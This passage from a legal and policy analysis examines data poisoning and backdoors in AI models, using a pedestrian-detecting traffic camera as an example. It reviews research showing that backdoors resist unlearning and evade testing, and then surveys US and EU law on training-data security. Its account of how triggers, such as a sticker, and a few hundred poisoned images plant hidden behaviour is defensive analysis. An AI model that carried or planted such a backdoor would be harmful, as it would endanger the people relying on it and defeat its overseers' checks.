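In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper design in *Machine Unlearning*. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it combines the answers of models trained on separate parts of the data. To remove an image, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. With 20 equal parts, that is about a twentieth of the work. This suits a request to delete one person's photograph, but poison tends to be scattered. If 250 poisoned images fall at random into 20 parts, the chance that a given part contains none is:

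(19/20)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0003%

The developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models.

Other unlearning methods adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several on image classifiers and language models, and they failed to remove the effects of poisoning even with a fairly large computing budget. Behaviour that seems to have gone can also return. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned them on other facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the unlearned facts. They studied knowledge, not backdoors, but the result is a warning for any company that fine-tunes a model after its supplier has tried to remove the effects of poisoning.

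Fine-tuning also has mixed results against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their backdoor, while the one Hu and colleagues planted survived every later stage of training. A maker that knows the exact trigger has a better chance of removing the backdoor, but a slightly different trigger, such as an altered sticker, may still activate it.

Unlearning is an immature technique that may improve. The lack of a small, self-contained repair is closer to a fundamental limit, at least for models trained in the usual way, because many training examples shape the same weights.

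The lack of quick fixes also complicates the custom of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, reports that participants discussed whether this custom can work for flaws that nobody can patch. It adds that organisations may prefer not to look for such flaws.

### Tests

Suppose the maker shows the camera 10,000 photographs of pedestrians and it detects every one. By a common statistical rule, when n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence:

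3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

The result is impressive, but it applies only to people like those in the photographs. If none of them wears the attacker's sticker, the camera could still miss everyone who does.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of three-word triggers is:

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a million tests a second, this would take about four years. Adding a fourth word would raise it to about 200,000 years.

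Ordinary software has the same problem, because passing tests does not rule out a backdoor in the code. A dishonest programmer could add a secret password that unlocks every camera, and testers typing random passwords would never find it. Friedman and Leiserson mention a real attack, in which a still anonymous contributor hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. An engineer discovered it in 2024 while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

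A reviewer can read a program and notice a line that checks for a secret password. For some critical programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that no input leads to a forbidden action. No one can yet read a large model's weights that thoroughly, so reviewers have to rely more on testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will detect. The proof matters most to companies that build on a model trained by an unknown party. It assumes the attacker controls the whole training process, so it doesn't settle what someone who only posts images online can achieve.

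Testing therefore fails in principle for both code and models. Models have few good alternatives to testing, partly because the methods are still immature, and better ways of reading weights could provide more.

### Signatures

Of the security practices used for software, signing carries over best to AI models. The maker computes a hash of each file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The city checks the signature and the hashes with the matching public key, which would reveal whether anyone had swapped the model on its way to the crossing. This works the same way whether a file holds code, weights or photographs. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

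A signature on a finished model shows who released it but not what went into it. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), most mainstream training platforms produce no cryptographic evidence during training, so customers have to trust the developer. Erfan and colleagues summarise its proposed system as one that records the datasets and their hashes during training and signs the record. That would help an auditor in case A, but in cases B and C the maker's record would be properly signed even though the data was bad.

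Outsiders can check some ordinary programs by rebuilding them from their source code and confirming that the result is identical. Training an AI model rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, because of random choices and small differences between computers. Developers could reduce this variation, but few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model to check it.

### Where learned behaviour strains the law

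When a coding error causes an accident, an expert can show the court the error and what the programmer should have written. But suppose a camera at a pedestrian crossing fails to detect a woman even though its code is correct. An expert could show that the camera's AI model misses too many people, and perhaps that its training images were labeled incorrectly. Proving that particular images made the model miss the woman might require the original training set and a second model trained without those images. A rule limiting how often a camera may miss pedestrians would be easier to apply than one that requires an identifiable error.

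Harm can also occur without unauthorised access. In case B the attacker may have lawfully bought the website that hosted the images. In case C the contractor's staff had permission to open and label every file. A legal duty to keep intruders out, or to report a break-in, would cover neither case.

A backdoor may go undiscovered until someone first presents its trigger, which may be years after the maker trained the model. By then the maker may have deleted the training images, the labelling contractor may have closed, and any legal deadline that runs from the date of sale may have passed. Ordinary bugs can also stay hidden for decades, but the faulty code is usually still there to examine, whereas a model's weights don't include the images used to train it.

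Models built on a poisoned model can inherit its behaviour. Software libraries also pass on flaws, but companies can often replace a flawed library with a corrected version. Correcting a base model doesn't repair the models already fine-tuned from the poisoned version, so each company has to repeat its own training and tests on the corrected one. The CVE rules give products that share vulnerable code a single identifier, and it is unclear whether two models with a common ancestor but different weights count as sharing code. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the backdoor may come from a company that neither the camera maker nor the city has dealt with.

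## How guidance becomes enforceable in the United States

No general federal statute requires the maker of an AI product to check its training data. Guidance becomes enforceable when an agency writes it into a contract, a company claims to follow it, or a regulator asks for it before approving a product. A maker that has no such contract, needs no such approval, and promises nothing about its data can mostly ignore the guidance.

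### Software attestation and its repeal

In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, tried to make part of secure-by-design advice compulsory. Its memorandum M-22-18 told agencies to use commercial software only if the producer attested to following certain practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. A company officer signed the attestation form, and a deliberately false answer could be a crime.

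The form covered secure build environments, trustworthy sources of code, records of where code and third-party components came from, and automated checks for vulnerabilities. If the camera maker kept its training images in the same environment as its code, the form might have helped in case A, where an intruder altered the images. The form did not address labels, and it would have covered scraped images only if an agency counted datasets as "third-party components". NIST's SP 800-218A, which recommends checking data for poisoning, appeared a few months after the form and was never incorporated into it.

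President Biden's executive order of January 2025 called for federal purchasing rules that required attestations in contracts, along with supporting evidence for CISA to check. President Trump's order of June 2025 deleted those instructions. It kept the work on updating NIST's framework and directed defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to manage "AI software vulnerabilities" through their existing processes. Those processes rely largely on published vulnerability records, which would probably never include a poisoned dataset.

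On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05, 2026) rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memo. *Software De-Simplified* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that many in industry had already read the earlier reversal as a sign that the administration disliked the form. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their own risks. They may still use the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials on request, but they don't have to do either.

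The memo makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of what runs on the agency's network. This is in tension with the secure-by-design principle that producers should carry the burden of security, although OMB accepts that agencies have to rely on them.

OMB complained that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, disagreed in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode's main concern was that the attestation form covered too few of NIST's practices. Lipner did not find the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. His argument is persuasive for large software companies but less so for a small camera maker. The repeal removed little actual protection for training data, but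 it did remove a government-wide form to which OMB could later have added a question about data.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has since introduced its own AI contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy. A company that trained on unfiltered web text would have trouble showing that it had made reasonable efforts.

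The GSA clause also lets the government run its own tests and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes answers less truthful or weakens safeguards. These provisions concern the model's output, so they would work best against data poisoning that visibly degrades a model. The medical models trained on misinformation passed standard tests, so government testers could miss the same problem.

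### The defence act

Congress has addressed data poisoning in a statute. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 with nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Sections 1512 and 1513 deal with security, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces both (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025; *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

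| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The Defense Department | The department, then its AI contractors |
| Is data poisoning named? | No, though supply chain attacks and model tampering are | Yes, as a supply chain risk |
| Is training data named? | No | Yes, as "data used in the development" of a system |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August | Status update by 16 June 2026, none for the framework or the contract rules |

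The list of threats in section 1512 is open-ended, and the policy must also set standards that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", so the department could easily treat poisoning as covered. But the section regulates the department's own practices and doesn't directly impose any obligations on suppliers.

Section 1513 could create an enforceable duty. It requires the department to write a security framework and then amend its purchasing rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it must follow the framework. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the provision will give vendors a market incentive to adopt security by design and guard against poisoned training data. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that both sections could help the department prepare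 for insiders and outsiders who poison data to change a model's goals.

The wording allows the department to do less. Security has to be proportional to the risk of a system "being stolen or tampered with", which would not obviously include careless labels. The framework must put the most capable AI systems first, so a small model that spots people near a military vehicle might get little attention. The department must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. A labelling firm without its own contract with the department would have duties only if the new rules extended to subcontractors.

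Contractors have no obligations under section 1513 until the purchasing rules change. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* compares the section with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for certifying defence contractors' security, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to finalise. The comparison is also discouraging because section 1513 tells the department to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC where feasible, and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has suspended CMMC's second phase. The first phase began in November 2025, and the office of the department's chief information officer, DoD CIO, lists the programme as paused in that phase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that officials were still working through contractors' suggestions for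 reform in September 2026.

*The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the section 1512 report to Congress as still owed three weeks before its deadline. Some senators want to add to these provisions. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October on a bill that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, although its guidance for them would again be voluntary.

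### False claims about security

A company that sells to the government can also be liable for what it says about its security. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Anyone with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

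Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department's announcement, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, alleges that the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software between 2016 and 2023, lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing the problems, and falsely claimed that the software met international and NIST cybersecurity standards. The announcement mentions no break-in. The whistleblower, a former Illumina director, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement.

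Illumina denied the allegations and settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the case is better evidence of what the government will allege than of what the law requires. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* places it in a series of cybersecurity settlements under the current administration.

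The same theory would work for training data. NIST's SP 800-218A is voluntary, but suppose an AI vendor told an agency that it followed the publication when it had never checked its data for poisoning. A former employee could bring much the same case as the one against Illumina, even if the data turned out to be clean.

But the statement would have to matter to the government's decision to pay, a test the Supreme Court called "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). An agency that never asked about training data would struggle to show that it mattered to that decision. M-26-05 makes showing this harder, since agencies no longer have to ask producers for any attestation.

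The wording of a promise also matters. A vendor that had never checked its data could truthfully sign the NSA sheet's certificate of no known compromised material. But if the certificate stated that the vendor had screened every image with a particular tool on a particular date, a vendor that skipped the screening would be making a statement its staff knew was false.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

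The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against most companies, whether or not they sell to the government. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions.

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that it had trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people, plus variants it generated from them, and that it lacked evidence for its claim that the software had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to misrepresent its software's accuracy. The settlement didn't require it to train on better data. If the company had said nothing about its training set, the FTC would have had no claim about its size to challenge.

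Silence can be deceptive when it leaves a false impression, but the FTC applies this rule narrowly. In *International Harvester* (1984), it found no deception where a company had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and burn them. Selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably fit for use, and the accidents were too rare to make that implication false. By the same reasoning, selling a camera as a "pedestrian detector" implies that it detects pedestrians. That claim is arguably false if the camera routinely misses wheelchair users. A deception case would be weak if the camera misses only people with an attacker's sticker, because it still works for nearly everyone.

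The FTC did find the tractor company's silence unfair, and a finding of unfairness doesn't require a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The woman on the crossing could hardly have avoided her injury. Weighing costs and benefits would favour her most where a cheap precaution was available, such as a second reviewer in case C. It would be harder to call a maker's conduct unfair in case B if no filter available at the time would have caught the altered images.

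The closest precedent on poor data is the FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed and accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had loaded the system with low-quality images and had failed to test its accuracy. The images were reference pictures of suspects rather than training data, and Rite Aid used the system but did not make it. Still, the FTC treated carelessness about data as unfair without having to show that Rite Aid had made any promise about image quality.

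The FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images, along with any algorithms developed from them. The agency had imposed a similar remedy in 2021 on Everalbum, a photo app that trained facial recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent. Neither case involved poisoning, but deletion would suit a poisoned model because less drastic repairs are unreliable. The FTC would first have to prove a violation or reach a settlement.

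The FTC's orders also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order didn't tell the company what to do. An order to keep poisoned data out of a training set would probably fail for the same reason. An order to record hashes, web addresses and download dates would have a much better chance. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so the main financial threat is the penalty for breaking an order later.

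### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more leverage than the FTC because it reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, provide a software bill of materials, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Failing to comply violates federal law.

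Section 524B doesn't mention training data. The FDA explains the section in guidance that it last revised in February 2026. It says this version replaces the one from June 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the revision as an update to fit new quality management rules.

A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on AI-enabled devices, addresses data poisoning. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft defines the term as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data". Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists suggested defences, including hashes on training data, anomaly detection and checks that data is authentic.

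The draft also covers labelling in more detail than the American security guidance. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe their annotators' expertise and instructions, and to explain how they checked the labels, how they settled disagreements between annotators, and what they will do about wrong labels. It recommends that annotators work without seeing each other's decisions. A company that builds on another party's model should identify the data used to train it. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data.

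Suppose the contractor in case C had been marking tumours on X-rays instead of pedestrians in street scenes. An FDA reviewer could read the contractor's instructions before the product went on sale and notice that they left out a type of tumour. Testing the product on images from another hospital, with diagnoses by other doctors, might also expose the errors. Both checks would be much less effective against a backdoor.

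The document is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will be non-binding. Yet Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and about products that never connect to the internet. The firm sells advice on such questions, so it has some interest in stressing them, but it also sees many applications. A manufacturer waiting for permission to sell has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions, whatever the draft's legal status.

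### California's disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to describe their training data, but not to check it. Since January 2026, they have had to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of labels, when they collected the data, and whether and why they cleaned it. A developer that did no cleaning can still comply if it discloses this.

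Mandatory disclosure helps when developers would otherwise say nothing about their training data. If a developer publishes a false account of how it cleaned its data, the FTC or California's attorney general could treat the account as deceptive. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably rely on its general unfair competition law. The summaries that AB 2013 requires are too coarse to trace poisoned data to a particular website.

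SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the statute sets no matching requirement for training data.

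These large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that voluntarily included data checks in its framework would therefore be required to carry them out, which gives it a reason to word the checks loosely or leave them out.

### What the city could do

Hardly any of these rules apply automatically to the crossing camera. It isn't a medical device and contains no language model, and its buyer is a city, not a federal agency. AB 2013 doesn't cover the camera because it generates no content, and SB 53 doesn't because its model is far too small. The FTC could act on a false advertisement or an unfair practice, but it brings few cases and chooses them itself.

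The False Claims Act might apply if the city paid with a federal grant, because the act can cover claims for federal money that a local government spends on a federal programme. California and some other states have similar laws that protect cities' own funds. All these laws require a false claim or statement, so the city's contract should include promises that an inspector could check.

| Promise by the camera maker | Case it addresses | Evidence of a breach |
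|---|---|---|
| It hashed every image on receipt, stored the hashes separately and checked them before training | A | Missing hashes, or no record of the check |
| It recorded the web address and download date of every scraped image | B | Images without records |
| A second firm relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen images under its own instructions, and the city received the results | C | No report, or invented results |
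| A separate motion sensor keeps the lights red while anything is moving on the crossing | A, B and C | A failed test at the crossing |

If the maker broke one of these promises, the city could sue for breach of contract. If the maker had lied to get paid, the city might also have a claim under a state false claims law. The first two promises would cost little to keep, though the second would help in case B only after somebody had identified the website. The third would cost more but would probably have exposed the contractor's work in case C, whether haste or bribery caused it.

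A city ordering a few dozen cameras may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. The federal government does, and other buyers could have copied its attestation form. That is one reason the repeal of the attestation matters, even though the form barely covered training data. The injured woman is not a party to the city's contract, and any damages for breach would normally go to the city.

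## The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) turns much of secure-by-design policy into legal requirements. Manufacturers must build security into connected products, fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale and report attacks. The preamble mentions data poisoning but none of the requirements do, so what a camera maker must do to protect its training images depends on how broadly one reads the rules about products.

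### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that is likely to connect to another device or a network. The crossing camera qualifies because it controls traffic lights. The Act excludes products with their own security rules, such as medical devices and type-approved cars, so it would not cover the same pedestrian detector if a carmaker installed it in such a car.

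Many AI services also fall outside the Act because the customer never receives a product. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), standalone software that a provider runs as a cloud service is not a product with digital elements. The Commission's final guidance also excludes software that users only access remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act therefore does not cover a chatbot used in a browser.

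The Act covers remote data processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer is responsible for the software. If the camera sent its pictures to a model on the maker's server, that model would be part of the product. The servers behind a chatbot company's phone app also seem to be covered, although the browser version of the chatbot would not be. If the camera relied on another company's online model, the maker would still have to consider the risks of that dependency, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components*, a guide by the compliance vendor Sorena.

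The Act is less clear about a model that a developer sells as a file. It defines software as "computer code", which a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains generally means machine code or source code. A file of weights is neither, so a developer that sold only weights could argue that it supplied no software. This argument would not help the camera maker, because its product is hardware. The Act generally exempts developers who give away open-source software without making money from it, so a camera maker that builds on a free model may carry the duties alone.

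The Act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most other obligations begin on 11 December 2027. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Orrick, September 2026), a law firm's summary, confirms both dates. Cameras that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design requirements unless the maker later modifies them substantially, but the reporting duty already covers them.

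### The wide reading

On a wide reading, a camera trained on poisoned images breaches the Act because its maker developed it insecurely. The essential requirements in Annex I begin with a general one, that products be "designed, developed and produced" so that their cybersecurity is appropriate to the risks. Training is part of development, and makes up most of the development of a pedestrian detector. Manufacturers must also assess cybersecurity risks and act on the results at every stage from planning to maintenance.

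The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include flaws caused by training data. It covers "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not mention code. A camera that fails to detect anyone wearing a certain sticker has such a flaw, whether the cause is a line of code or a few hundred training photographs.

Recital 51 in the preamble is the best support for the wide reading. It concerns products that are also high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The crossing camera is probably one of these, because it is a safety component in managing road traffic. The risk assessment for such a product should consider "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, behaviour or performance", and the recital gives data poisoning as an example. A recital cannot create a duty on its own, but EU courts use recitals to interpret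 unclear articles. This one shows that the legislators thought the Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment could deal with poisoning.

### The narrow reading

The more specific requirements fit training data badly. One requires products to protect the integrity of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". The camera could not protect the training images because it never held them, and when the intruder in case A altered them, it had no user who could have authorised or refused the change. *Position* (2024), a paper on how regulation will affect software security research, likewise summarises the clause as protecting data during storage, processing and transport. The clause would, however, cover an attack that replaced the weights in an installed camera.

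The training servers do not count as remote data processing either, because the camera still detects people when the servers are switched off. Under Recital 11, the rules on remote processing do not cover the security of a manufacturer's whole network.

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that components from other companies do not compromise their products. A component is software or hardware intended for integration into a system. A dataset is neither software nor hardware, so the duty does not cover the web pages in case B or the labelling contractor in case C. A pretrained model is more likely to count as a component, at least if it comes with code. The preamble suggests checking whether a component bears the CE marking (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), receives regular security updates and has any entries in vulnerability databases. A model with a hidden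 backdoor could pass all these checks. The preamble also suggests additional security tests, which might find the backdoor if the tester knew what to look for.

The bill of materials has the same limit. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the product uses directly. Manufacturers need not publish it. The Commission may specify its format and elements, but has little basis for requiring datasets in it as long as the law defines it as a record of components.

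*A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) compares the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It finds overlaps on integrity, data minimisation and security testing, among other subjects, and lists seven new requirements, such as security patches and a bill of materials. Neither the overlaps nor the new requirements include accuracy, which the GDPR requires of personal data. The Act's integrity clause is about keeping data unchanged, and no clause requires the data to be sound.

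### Which reading the text favours

The narrow reading is right that no provision requires a manufacturer to protect, list or check training data as such. But the Act still covers product weaknesses that came from data, as the wide reading holds, because the general requirement in Annex I is separate from the specific ones and has no exception for such weaknesses. A manufacturer that trained a model on scraped images and never considered poisoning would have trouble showing that its product's security was appropriate to the risks.

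For attacks on the product, the text supports the wide reading, but the duty is loose. A maker could consider poisoning, judge it unlikely because few attacks are known, and add a motion sensor instead of checking its training images. This might well comply, since Annex I also requires designs that reduce the impact of an incident. The sensor would also protect pedestrians better than most data checks.

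A maker could also comply while missing a backdoor, because the Act bans only *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. On its own, the ban would give makers an incentive not to look for backdoors. Annex I reduces that incentive by requiring "effective and regular tests".

The wide reading has less support for AI products that are not high-risk, because recital 51 does not mention them. The recital may omit them because it deals with an overlap between two laws that those products do not raise. One could also infer that the legislators meant to leave poisoning out for those products, but the first explanation is simpler.

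Official explanations have not settled the matter. The Commission's FAQs discuss how the Act interacts with nine other laws, but not with the AI Act, and the draft guidance left that interaction to possible later guidance. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is non-binding, although authorities are expected to consult it. In a press release that month, the Commission associated the AI Act with risks from AI models and the Cyber Resilience Act with hardware and software products. That division hints at a narrow reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, although a press release is poor evidence of what a statute means.

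Scholars have mostly written about other parts of the Act. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI tools that find and exploit vulnerabilities, sets aside whether attacks on AI products fit the Act's obligations, calling this "a real question but not ours". *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) treats the Cyber Resilience Act as a minimum for products in general and discusses attacks specific to machine learning under the AI Act.

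A harmonised standard could define "appropriate" security for a trained model, and companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply. But none had been cited for this Act by late July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

### Article 12 and the AI Act

The AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, in Article 15. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if three conditions hold:

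1. The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability-handling requirements in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires.

Without the third condition, a manufacturer could adopt the narrow reading, ignore its training data, and still count as having dealt with poisoning under the AI Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act's template for the declaration has only a line for additional information where this demonstration could go, and the manufacturer issues the declaration on its own responsibility. A draft European standard could make the condition more concrete. According to iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, the draft includes measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pretrained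 components.

The presumption covers only cybersecurity. Article 12 expressly leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements in place, and it does not replace the Act's data quality rules. In case C, a camera that misses pedestrians because its training data was carelessly labelled could meet every condition of Article 12 and still be too inaccurate to sell under the AI Act.

### Reporting a backdoor

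Suppose a researcher discovers that the camera ignores anyone wearing a particular sticker and tells the maker. The maker may report this to the authorities but does not have to. The reporting duty covers "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. The preamble exempts discoveries made in good-faith testing.

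The duty would begin if the maker learned that someone had used the sticker to cause a collision. The maker probably could not justify staying silent on the grounds that the culprit never broke into anything. The Act's preamble does describe active exploitation as involving a "security breach", but the Act's definition requires only exploitation without permission, not unauthorised access.

The maker would then have 24 hours to send an early warning to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and the maker must also inform affected users, including the city. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. A stopgap that runs the traffic lights without the model would start that 14-day period, even if nobody could correct the model. The response team can also ask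 for interim reports.

All of these duties depend on when the maker becomes aware of the exploitation. According to the guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a maker aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide adds that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when the maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability. An engineer can often confirm a coding flaw in hours, but the first sign of a backdoor may be an unexplained accident. Telling the backdoor from an ordinary error could take weeks of testing, and the maker decides how quickly to run the tests.

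Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including events that could harm a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. According to the preamble, severe incidents affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the cybersecurity risk for users or other people. The break-in in case A fits this description well, even if no camera has failed yet. The reporting duty therefore covers the manufacturer's own storage more clearly than the integrity clause does.

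### "Without delay" when the remedy is retraining

Manufacturers must address vulnerabilities "without delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days. The duty depends on the risk, and security updates are only one way to meet it. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* reports that, according to the Commission's FAQs, not every vulnerability needs a patch, but the manufacturer must assess the risk.

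Because retraining can be slow, a sensible interpretation is that the maker should reduce the danger first and repair the model afterwards. Within a day, the camera maker could send an update that ignores the model and gives every pedestrian a long fixed crossing time. It could then retrain the model and test the replacement. If it left the cameras unchanged during retraining, it could hardly claim to have acted without delay.

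The Act also requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. This is difficult with a retrained model, because its behaviour may change in many ways at once. According to the preamble, an update that changes a product's performance solely to reduce a cybersecurity risk is not normally a substantial modification, so it does not require a new conformity assessment. An update that also added cyclist detection might require one.

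Makers must provide security support for at least five years, or longer if people will probably use the product for longer. During this time, the Act requires them to keep technical documentation but not their training images. But the duty to repair the camera gives them a practical reason to keep the images, or a record of where to find them, in case they have to retrain the model.

### Fines and supervision

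Each EU country appoints authorities to enforce the Act, but for high-risk AI systems, the authorities responsible for the AI Act enforce it. Enforcement authorities can demand the data they need to assess how a company designed and developed a product, which could include training records if the wide reading is right. They can also order corrections, a withdrawal or a recall.

| Breach | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
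|---|---|
| Essential requirements, manufacturers' main duties or reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Various other duties, such as giving authorities access to data | €10 million or 2% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities | €5 million or 1% |

For the most serious breaches, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once annual turnover passes €600 million:

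€15 million ÷ 0.025 = €600 million

The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines is also not among the provisions that apply early, so the Act appears to provide no fines for breaching the reporting duty until December 2027.

### Cases A, B and C

The table assumes that the Act applies in full and that the wide reading is correct.

| | A: altered in storage | B: scraped from public pages | C: wrong labels |
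|---|---|---|---|
| Must the risk assessment consider it? | Yes | Yes | Bribery, yes; haste, probably not |
| Does the integrity clause protect the training data? | No | No | No |
| Does the duty of due diligence on components apply? | No | No | No |
| Must the maker report it once aware? | Yes, as a severe incident | If someone exploits the flaw; otherwise doubtful | Bribery, possibly; haste, no |

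In case A, an authority could ask why an intruder was able to alter the images and why nobody compared hashes before training. Case B is harder because no one knows how much filtering is "appropriate". An authority could easily fine a maker that never considered poisoning, but one that used the best available filters and still missed the altered images would have a good defence.

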